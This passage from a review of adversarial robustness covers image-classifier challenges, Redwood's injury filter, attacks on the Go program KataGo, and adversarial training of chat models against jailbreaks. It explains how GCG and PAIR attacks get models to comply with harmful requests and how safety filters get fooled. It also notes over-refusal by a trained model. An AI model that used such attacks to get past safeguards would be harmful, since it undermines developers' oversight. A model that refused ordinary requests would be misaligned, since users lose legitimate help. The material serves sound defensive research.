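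Bartoldson and colleagues worry that the failure to solve even CIFAR-10 means that making large language models robust may be impractical or impossible. Language is probably harder to defend than images, because projected gradient descent needs input values that can change gradually and an agreed limit on how much they change, and text has neither. Training against one set of attacks may also give little protection against others. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, for example, was robust up to the limit used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply just beyond it.

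Other differences favour the developer of a language model, who may need to prevent only a few kinds of serious failure and can keep the model's parameters secret. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 46% of images correctly when the attacker had full access to it, 64% when the attacker developed the changes on a separately trained copy, and 86% when that copy was trained without any defence. In the last two cases the attacker could not test changes on the real network, but someone attacking a public chatbot can see each reply and try again.

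## A contest without limits on the attacker: the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge

Attackers in the standard CIFAR-10 test must stay within the pixel limit, but someone trying to fool a real system can often send it any picture. In September 2018, Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson, Paul Christiano and Ian Goodfellow, researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI, proposed a public contest that gave attackers this freedom. A defender would have to build an image classifier that never confidently mistook a bird for a bicycle, or the reverse, whatever picture an attacker sent.

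### Why the organisers dropped the pixel limit

The organisers' paper, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, points out that even if a classifier resists small pixel changes, an attacker can still fool it by rotating the picture a little or by trying ordinary pictures until it gets one wrong.

The paper also estimates how few of all possible pictures the pixel limit covers. With a limit of 16 brightness steps, each pixel can take about 32 of its 256 possible values, or one in eight. For pictures of 229 by 229 pixels, treated as having one value per pixel, the permitted changes to all 40,152 pictures in an ImageNet test set cover about one in 10^47,354 of all possible pictures. (The paper gives one in 10^4494, which does not follow from its own formula.) The rotated picture is a better argument than this fraction, which is of little use for judging real attacks because almost all possible pictures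 are static that nobody would call a bird or a bicycle.

The contest counted only confident mistakes. A home assistant with low confidence about whom its owner wants to text can ask, but one that is confident and wrong may send a private message to a stranger. Image classifiers often report high confidence in blatant errors, so users cannot avoid the problem by trusting them only when their confidence is high.

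### The rules

The organisers chose telling birds from bicycles as the task because people find it easy and a classifier can do it perfectly on ordinary pictures, but nobody could solve it with a handwritten program. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) lists ways to attack, such as photographing a bird, rendering one with 3D software, editing several pictures together or using an image generator.

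At least three people would then judge each submitted picture. It counted only if they all agreed that it definitely showed one of the two objects and definitely not the other. The object also had to be real or photorealistic, fill at least half of the picture, and be completely visible. These conditions removed unfair cases such as a bird riding a bicycle, but they also limited the "unrestricted" attacker, who could not submit a bird partly hidden by a branch even though anyone would recognise it.

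A classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the organisers required each classifier to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures, and to get those labels right. It could abstain on any other picture.

Attackers would receive the classifier's parameters and the code used to train and run it. The organisers required this white-box access because they wanted classifiers that make no confident mistakes, and hiding the parameters might only make the mistakes harder to find. Each team could submit ten pictures a day but test as many as it liked on its own copy of the classifier.

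A single confident mistake would break a defence. The organisers had not yet fixed the size of the prize pool, but half of it would go to the first defence to survive 90 days of attacks by teams competing for prizes. The other half would fund smaller prizes for the teams that broke defences. The organisers planned to publish the attackers' pictures every week, and any new defence had to withstand all the earlier pictures before it could enter.

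This is a much stricter standard than high robust accuracy, which allows some mistakes. Even if a defense had survived for 90 days, it might still have failed on a picture that people with full access and a financial reason to look had not found.

### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, to test their system and to check that defenders could at least beat attacks known in advance. The spatial attack tries many combinations of rotation and shift. SPSA changes each pixel value within a limit, using the effect of small random changes on the classifier's output to estimate which changes help. The boundary attack also changes pixels, but it needs only the classifier's final decision. It moves along the border between the two labels in search of a wrongly labelled picture as close as possible to the original.

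The contest's public repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists these results for birds and bicycles. The column for ordinary damage covers common kinds of image corruption not designed to fool the classifier.

| Entry | Date | Clean | Ordinary damage | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
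| Undefended network, trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All figures are accuracies at 80% coverage, meaning each classifier could abstain on the fifth of the pictures on which it was least confident. The undefended networks still got at most 8% right under the two pixel attacks, below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Letting an ordinary network abstain when its confidence is low therefore does very little against these attacks.

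TRADESv2 adapts TRADES, the training method that balances accuracy against robustness, to also handle rotations and shifts. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a network trained with it, the altered pictures of bicycles took on obvious features of birds. Human judges in the main contest might have rejected some pictures like these as ambiguous.

The warm-up also had a second, simpler dataset. A small network trained with projected gradient descent classified all of its clean pictures correctly, but got 19.6% right under the SPSA attack and none under the spatial or boundary attacks.

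A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness. The organisers showed this by building a deliberately "uninteresting" defence that completely stopped both pixel attacks. It added a little random noise to the picture and rounded the classifier's output to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the border that the boundary attack follows, and the rounding hides the small changes in output that SPSA relies on. An attacker who knew about these two tricks could choose another method. Judging by its name, Qin and Uesato's entry seems to have used adversarial training, which is a more serious defence, but its score alone can't show how it would do against new attacks. The boundary attack also supplied only 100 pictures, so a defence with a perfect score against it could still have a failure rate of a few per cent.

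### What became of the main contest

After the December 2019 entry, the organisers wrote in the repository that they were verifying its result with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The repository later moved to the account of Open Philanthropy, a funder for which Olsson investigated grants, and its code last changed on 17 September 2020. Neither its front page nor its later listing records a launch, a defence opened to attack for prizes, or a winner.

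The challenge produced detailed rules and a completed scoreboard for three fixed attacks, but no known result against unrestricted attackers. It is therefore wrong to cite it as a contest that every defence lost, and Qin and Uesato's perfect score does not show that their classifier would have won.

### What the right to abstain changes

A classifier that must always answer has to put every strange picture of a bird on the correct side of a single boundary. A classifier that can abstain can leave a wide gap between "bird" and "bicycle" and answer only when a picture clearly belongs to one class. It still has to recognise unusual pictures, but that may be easier than labelling them correctly.

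The artificial example of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, shows how much abstaining can help. A classifier that always answers and has 99% clean accuracy gets at least 81% of attacked inputs wrong. A classifier that answers only when the strong feature agrees with the average of the weak ones answers about 95% of clean inputs, almost all of them correctly. If an attacker reverses the weak features, they disagree with the strong feature about 95% of the time, and this classifier abstains. It answers wrongly only in the other 5% of cases, where the strong feature was already misleading before the attack.

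Abstention has greatly reduced mistakes here, but the attacker can now make the classifier abstain on almost every input. This may be acceptable if a person can take over, as when a moderator reviews uncertain pictures, but much less so in a self-driving car that must decide immediately whether someone is in the road.

The rules allowed a defender to try to win by abstaining on everything that did not look like a clean test photograph, and they explicitly accepted abstention on all adversarial inputs. A defender could not simply memorise the test photographs, because they were private. Someone might still have learned about them by submitting many versions of a defence, so the organisers reserved the right to run further tests.

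Even a very cautious classifier would have had to withstand attack, because it had to answer most new clean photographs. An attacker could easily find a picture of a bird that it labeled correctly and alter that picture step by step. The classifier would have to start abstaining before its answer changed to "bicycle". The part of the program that decides when to abstain is therefore a classifier too, and the attacker has full access to it. Programs designed to detect AutoAttack's pictures face the same difficulty. Abstaining on unusual pictures would protect against many attacks, but small changes to ordinary pictures would remain a problem.

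The objection is stronger when applied to the value of winning. A winning classifier might abstain on every bird photographed in snow or at night, as long as it answered 80% of the clean pictures in the private set. It would meet the contest's standard of safety but have limited use elsewhere. For a chatbot, whose users ask for all sorts of unusual things, the equivalent would be severe over-refusal. Even declining one ordinary request in five would be too often for most purposes.

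### Attacks that the developer did not expect

Other researchers have tested a narrower part of the problem by training classifiers against one kind of attack and then attacking them with other kinds. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues used 32 attacks of five types on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories. One type warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Training against strong warping made the classifiers more resistant to it but less resistant to the other four types.

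*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), a larger study by the same team, compared 48 adversarially trained networks. It used six attacks as the unforeseen ones, including artificial fog and snow that an algorithm adjusts to cause as many errors as possible. The score for each attack is relative to the best results of networks trained against that attack, which count as 100.

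An ordinary network scored 7 against the pixel attack and averaged 14 against the unforeseen attacks. Adversarial training with a limit of 4 brightness steps raised these scores to 72 and 42. With a limit of 16 steps, the score against the pixel attack rose to 89, but the average against unforeseen attacks fell to 38, and with 32 steps that average fell to 32. Training with larger limits made the networks more specialised, and anyone who tested only the pixel attack would have missed the decline.

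Training against changes of limited straight-line length worked better, with an average of 51 against unforeseen attacks. Training against both types of change took twice as much computation and raised the average by only 0.2 points. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered pictures and uses no attacks, raised another network's average from 13 to 23 without lowering its clean accuracy. That is far below what adversarial training achieved, but it suggests that more varied training data can help against unforeseen attacks.

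In a later, rewritten version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the test to nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new, and used eight for their main results. The attacks include wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons and uneven pixelation. The researchers also asked people to check that the attacked pictures still showed the same objects. The table gives accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are common network designs, and DINOv2 is a model trained on a very large collection of pictures.

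| Model | Clean | Pixel attack, 4/255 | Average of eight unforeseen attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against pixel attack | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained against changes of limited length | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained against pixel attack | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
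| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

Adversarial training carries over to unforeseen attacks to some extent, since it raised ResNet-50's average against them from 1.6% to 10.0% or 13.9%. But DINOv2, the most robust model on average, had no adversarial training and did poorly against the pixel attack. ConvNeXt-V2-large failed on every picture under the pixel attack, yet its average against the unforeseen attacks was almost as high as that of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base. Ranking these models by robustness to pixel changes would therefore misrepresent how well they handle other attacks.

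The average also overstates security. A real attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so the last column matters more here. ConvNeXt-base gets 22.3% of pictures right on average, but only 2.5% against the coloured polygons. An attacker who could choose a different method for each picture would do at least as well. Even with eight attacks instead of one, the experiments fall far short of testing an attacker who may submit any picture, because each attack still has a limit on its strength.

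Better training can narrow the gap. On CIFAR-10, Kaufmann and colleagues combined TRADES with PixMix, which blends training pictures with other images. This raised average accuracy against unforeseen attacks from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. CIFAR-10 pictures are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

### Pictures on which robust classifiers disagree

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), Reznik, Sipper and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures, without a starting picture, on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed. They chose four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained with a limit of 4/255 per pixel. For each picture, they assigned the two classifiers in a pair different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". A search then adjusted the generator's input until each classifier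 gave its assigned label a high probability. The search needed only the classifiers' output probabilities, not their parameters.

For each combination of classifiers and labels, the researchers kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, 1,008 in all. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier's answers matched an individual person's only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other nine people matched that person's 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' match rate was similar on pictures where all ten people agreed, between 45.3% and 54.5%.

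The average is about 50% because of how the researchers selected the pictures. There were only two labels, and the two classifiers disagreed on every picture, so a person who disagreed with one classifier had to agree with the other. The four results therefore average exactly 50%, and would have however good the classifiers were. None of the four did much better than the others, and this is the informative finding. If one had shared people's judgments, it would have scored far above 50% and the others below. When Reznik and colleagues simulated this case, the humanlike classifier agreed with people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

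These figures show that a search outside the pixel limit can find pictures that people label consistently and a robust classifier labels differently. They are not error rates for ordinary pictures, or even for typical generated ones. In the 2018 contest, one picture that people and the classifier labelled differently might have been enough to break a defence, but many of these would not have qualified. The bird-or-bicycle judges had to be certain of what they saw, while the people labelling these pictures had to choose one of two labels and could not answer "neither", and some of the pictures were hard to recognise.

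Reznik and colleagues also tested classifiers on pictures that had not been designed to make them disagree, which avoids the forced average. The original four agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3% of the same pictures. The gap might be smaller on other images, because these were chosen because some robust classifiers disagree about them.

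Adversarial training does not directly teach a classifier how to label pictures far from the ones it was trained on. Among the 17 additional classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. With so few models, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to expect that improving robustness within the pixel limit alone will make classifiers label unfamiliar pictures as people do.

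## Experiments in two narrow tasks: an injury filter and the game of Go

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to build a filter for stories that would never let through a sentence in which someone gets hurt. Paul Christiano, one of the organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest, proposed the experiment, which aimed for a similarly strict standard with text. Other researchers attacked and then tried to defend a program that plays Go far better than any human. Both tasks are much narrower than a chatbot's, and people can usually agree on what counts as a failure. The attackers could write any short story or play any legal move, so they were not limited to small changes.

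### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used one language model to read three sentences of fan fiction and write a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the first model tried again, up to 100 times. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, as did illness and death.

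The team trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 snippets, each three sentences plus a continuation, that people had labelled as injurious or harmless. They then ran three rounds of attacks, and after each round they trained a new classifier on all the data collected so far.

| Round | Source of the new snippets | Training snippets | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual attacks | Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed | 1,492 | 46% |
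| Automatic paraphrases | GPT-3 reworded the manual attacks, and the team kept versions that the classifier missed | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | Contractors edited snippets with the help of a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. This gave the contractors a signal of progress like the one that automated attacks rely on.

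The researchers chose the strictest threshold that hardly affected the quality of the stories, which meant discarding any sentence with a score above about 0.2%. People who compared filtered and unfiltered continuations liked them almost equally. The classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, which matters little in a story because it can continue in many other ways, but a chatbot cannot so easily replace the answer a user asked for.

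To test the classifiers on ordinary stories, the team collected about 100,000 new snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. Every version missed only two or three of these, including the baseline, which had no training on attacks. The low failure rate therefore came from the strict threshold. Adversarial training made no measurable difference, but with so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

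Failures were much easier to find by deliberate attack than by random sampling. The team estimated that the system with the baseline classifier would produce an injury about once in 33,000 random stories, but contractors using the tool needed only 13 minutes on average to get one past the same classifier. After all three rounds of adversarial training, that average rose to 26 minutes. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44. Training roughly doubled the time an attack took, but one person using the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day.

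The final classifier also caught most of the injuries that had fooled earlier versions. The attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on those versions, which suggests that Ziegler and colleagues removed some old weaknesses without adding many new ones.

### Redwood's second look at its results

In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), reassessed the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and he wrote that they "fell well short" of that. He also regretted the positive tone of Redwood's original announcement. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on random stories nor eliminated blatant failures. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool writing a continuation in which a character's eyes explode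 and he dies instantly. The classifier scored it 0.10%, low enough to pass.

Ziegler did not consider this a negative result for adversarial training in general, because the team's own choices could explain it. The team told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases. A typical one only hinted that somebody had died the day before. The classifier therefore had little training on blatant failures. The team also updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. More frequent updates might have stopped those tricks from working and forced the contractors to find others.

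The classifier was also small (304 million parameters) and learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although people had labelled about two thirds of them injurious.

These explanations are plausible, but Redwood did not test them by repeating the project. Some of them also make the measured improvement less impressive. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming much more robust to other attacks. With a threshold of 0.2%, it could catch the contractors' attacks by slightly raising its score for any text that looked like one of their rewrites. If so, the doubling in attack time overstates how much harder the classifier would be to fool in some other way.

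Another objection is that the classifier sometimes failed because it didn't understand the story. In a comment on the reassessment, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes as an injury when asked to go through the text step by step, but not when asked directly. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the example was built to fool a different model, and that the relevant question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 with the same tools. Thomas's point seems right, since an old attack is weak evidence about a new model. But Pope's experiment suggests that better comprehension would remove many of these failures, and current models understand text far better than GPT-3 or the classifier did. The Go experiments are useful here because the program under attack was already superhuman at its task.

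### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player who completely surrounds a group of enemy stones captures it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, while a search explores how the game might continue. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

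In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat another Go program, KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not use its parameters, so their access was between black-box and white-box. During a game, the attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

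The attacker's first successful strategy, used against KataGo with search switched off, was to lure it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This won 99.9% of games. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

A new attacker trained against the patched version learned a different strategy, the cyclic attack. The attacker leaves a small group of stones for KataGo to surround with a ring of its own stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move. It still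 won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Amateurs can beat the attacking program. It beats KataGo only because KataGo makes a mistake that a competent human would avoid, so the positions the program creates are adversarial examples in the sense used here. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

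### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) investigated whether KataGo could be made robust. They expected Go to favour the defender because KataGo's ordinary play is far beyond human ability, its weakness is simple enough to explain to a beginner, and an attacker has few legal moves to choose from. Accuracy and robustness also do not inherently conflict in Go, unlike in the artificial example of Tsipras and colleagues, because a perfect player would have no weakness to exploit.

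The table shows how often attackers won, with the number of search steps the defender used per move in brackets. The last column gives the compute used to train the new attacker as a share of the defender's, including any training carried over from earlier attackers.

| Defence | Earlier attacker's wins | New attacker's wins | Cost of new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | – | 97% (4,096) | 10% |
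| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| The same network, attacked with a new strategy | – | 91% (512) | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | About 3% (300) | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| The same network, attacked from an earlier starting point | – | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
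| Different network architecture | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

The results for 2022 and May 2023 come from Wang and colleagues, who put the cost of the original attack somewhat higher, at 14%.

**Hand-made positions.** KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun to train it against the cyclic attack. From December 2022, a small fraction of its practice games, at first 0.08%, started from hand-made positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo's new networks, but it won 47% of games after further training against them.

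Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 network with another variant of the cyclic attack and with a new attack they called the gift attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier position then prevents KataGo from capturing one in return. FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study, concluded in *Beyond the Board* that this network was harder to attack but that its defences were still incomplete.

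Wu then added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which beat the May 2024 network in most games even at 65,536 search steps per move. They started from an earlier attacker, so the additional training took only 293 days on a single graphics processor, less than 1% of the computation that had gone into KataGo by then.

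For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and did this nine times. In each defence round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth version still lost 59% of games at 4,096 search steps to the ninth attacker, which it had not trained against. The researchers also trained two attackers against the final version without using any of the intermediate versions. Both won more than 80% of games at 512 search steps, but only 4% or 5% at 4,096. The defence had therefore helped somewhat, since the original attack had easily worked against deeper search.

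The hardened program also became weaker at ordinary Go. It lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it started from when both used the same amount of search. Nothing in the rules of Go requires this drop in strength, so it must come from the training method.

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took about 18 times as much computation as training the defenders (5,114 processor-days versus 282). Tseng and colleagues see this as a reason for some optimism. If defending against a known attack takes so little computation, a faster way to generate attacks might let developers train against enough of them to make a Go program fully robust.

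KataGo uses a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to use local clues to judge whether a group is safe, a method that would fail on a large ring. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it plays at the level of the best humans when given enough search, and it won two of three games against professionals.

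The original attacker had never trained against the transformer program, yet it won 2.5% of games, and after further training it won 78%. So the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The attack required a lot of computation in this case, since the extra training alone took about 70% as much as training the transformer program. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because training a program only against opponents like itself may never produce the positions that expose its mistakes.

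A network that combines both designs may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a mixed network with a purely convolutional one, both trained on a million human games. Each played 720 games against the original cyclic attacker, from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost 70% of its games and the mixed one lost 24%. This is a large improvement, but it belongs in the "earlier attacker" column of the table, where every defence did well. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, so its robustness to one is unknown.

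### How far a patch reaches

To a human player, all the cyclic attacks are the same trick, and anyone who has learned to capture the small group inside the ring can beat every version. KataGo's training produced a much narrower defence, and the attack often worked again with a slightly different shape inside the ring or a larger ring. The injury classifier may have had the same problem, if it learned to recognise the contractors' habits better than it learned to recognise injuries.

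The rule against early passing worked better than any of the retraining. It reliably stopped the passing trick because the researchers could describe the mistake exactly and forbid it in every position. The attacker then had to look for a completely different weakness, and it found one. Nobody can write such a rule for injuries in a story or for most of the harms that developers want a chatbot to avoid.

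The most direct evidence against this pessimistic view of patching would be a steep rise in the computation needed for new attacks. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023. Their attacker needed more computation for each percentage point of win rate against the retrained KataGo than against the original, and they thought that much more adversarial training might make attacks impractical. The trend had not continued by May 2024, when KataGo had received 17 months of adversarial training instead of five. The new attacker won more often than the 2023 attacker and used less computation relative to KataGo's own training. The comparison is rough because both KataGo's network and the attackers' training settings had changed.

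The absolute amount of compute an attack needs also matters. Among the attackers in the table that beat the nine-round defence, the one that used the least compute still took 1,401 processor-days to train, or almost four years on one graphics processor. That would deter a casual attacker, but much less so once someone has published the games, because a skilled player can then copy the strategy by hand, as a human expert did with several of the newer attacks.

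A defence that withstood newly trained attackers would be even stronger evidence, but one failed attack would not be enough, because training an attacker is unpredictable. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight made little progress, so the defenders in those rounds looked robust, but the ninth attacker later beat all three. A convincing test would need several attackers with different starting points and a lot of compute, and the defender would have to beat all of them without becoming much worse at ordinary play.

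The pattern might also be specific to these systems. One was a small classifier with a few thousand examples of tool-assisted attacks, and the others were Go programs that learned mainly from self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting a deployed program update itself while someone is trying to exploit it, but they tested neither defence.

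## Experiments in adversarial training of language models

Redwood's injury filter and the Go program KataGo learned to resist the attacks they had trained on but stayed vulnerable to new ones. Since 2024, researchers have tried adversarial training on chat models, mostly to make them keep refusing dangerous requests under attack. They first had to make large changes to the method that worked on small images.

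### Why the image recipe does not carry over

The attack used in image training changes pixel values gradually, which is impossible with tokens. The gradient may show that a slight change to a token would help the attacker, but usually no other token differs from the original in just that way. The attacker has to swap whole tokens and test which swaps help. The best-known search of this kind, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), from the 2023 paper *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, looks for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

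GCG is slow. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed 20 minutes to make one adversarial prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters on one powerful graphics processor. At that rate, attacking 50,000 examples once each, the number of pictures in CIFAR-10's training set, would take almost two years.

Replies can't be labelled exactly as harmful or harmless, so researchers usually choose two replies to each harmful request in advance: a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, I can't do that", and a reply that starts to comply. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the compliant reply less likely. This is easy to compute, but refusing is not quite the same as avoiding harm, and a model can do well in training by refusing too much.

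### Training on discovered prompts

The *HarmBench* paper introduced a collection of harmful requests for testing models and a training method, R2D2. Simpler forms of adversarial training had already failed on language models. To save time, R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts throughout training. At each of 500 steps, the GCG attack improves a few of them against the current version of the model, which then learns to refuse them. Every 50 steps, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The model also trains on ordinary conversations so that it does not learn to refuse everything. Training took 16 hours on eight processors.

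GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with about 31% against two Llama 2 chat models. Those are different models, so the gap does not measure the effect of the training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer comparison with Zephyr 7B, a similar model trained without R2D2. On 40 requests, GCG succeeded 75% of the time against Zephyr and never against the R2D2 model. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded 87.5% of the time against Zephyr and 60% against the R2D2 model (the paper's text gives 40% for the second figure). Mazeika and colleagues had also found that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

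The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, only half a point below a comparable model. But it had partly learned to recognise the grammar of its training requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" and would explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. It answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests written in the same commanding style as the harmful ones.

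### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. These numbers can change gradually, so Xhonneux and colleagues attacked them instead of the tokens. Let *x* stand for the embeddings of a harmful request, *h* for a harmful reply and *r* for a refusal. The attack looks for the change δ\* that makes the harmful reply most likely, while moving no token's embedding by more than ε. The developer then solves

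$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Bigl[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta^{*})+\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta^{*})\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\Bigl[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr]$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The last term trains the model to give good answers *y* to ordinary requests. The second term can fall without limit as the probability of the harmful reply approaches zero. In early experiments it tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering ordinary requests, so the researchers largely stopped rewarding decreases in this term below a set value.

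The search takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, or 20 passes through the network, compared with about 2,570 for each R2D2 update. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the whole training takes at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. But they assumed 2,000 training steps for R2D2, and *HarmBench* describes 500. The saving may therefore be closer to 75-fold.

On Zephyr 7B, this training reduced GCG's success rate from 75% to 5% and PAIR's from 87.5% to 10%. On Mistral 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. MT-Bench scores dropped by 1.8 points on Zephyr and 0.9 on Mistral. When the researchers trained another small model, Gemma 2B, without any attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40. So the improvement comes from training on attacks rather than from extra practice at refusing.

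It is a little surprising that this works, since chatbot users can enter only text, not altered embeddings. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation. They studied a simplified transformer that learns to fit linear relationships from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper bound on its error when an attacker alters the last few examples. The bound falls as the ε used in training grows. Chat models are much more complicated than this transformer, so the theorem only partly explains the effect.

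Fu and Wang also trained six chat models this way and attacked them with 100 harmful requests. The win rate in the table is how often a judge model preferred a model's answers to ordinary requests over an older OpenAI model's answers.

| Model | GCG success, before and after | PAIR success, before and after | Win rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 85% → 13% | 64% → 8% | 77% → 37% |
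| Mistral 7B | 75% → 7% | 56% → 12% | 91% → 16% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41% → 24% | 24% → 13% | 87% → 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% → 3% | 42% → 5% | 86% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% → 21% | 46% → 15% | 91% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 42% → 18% | 21% → 4% | 64% → 42% |

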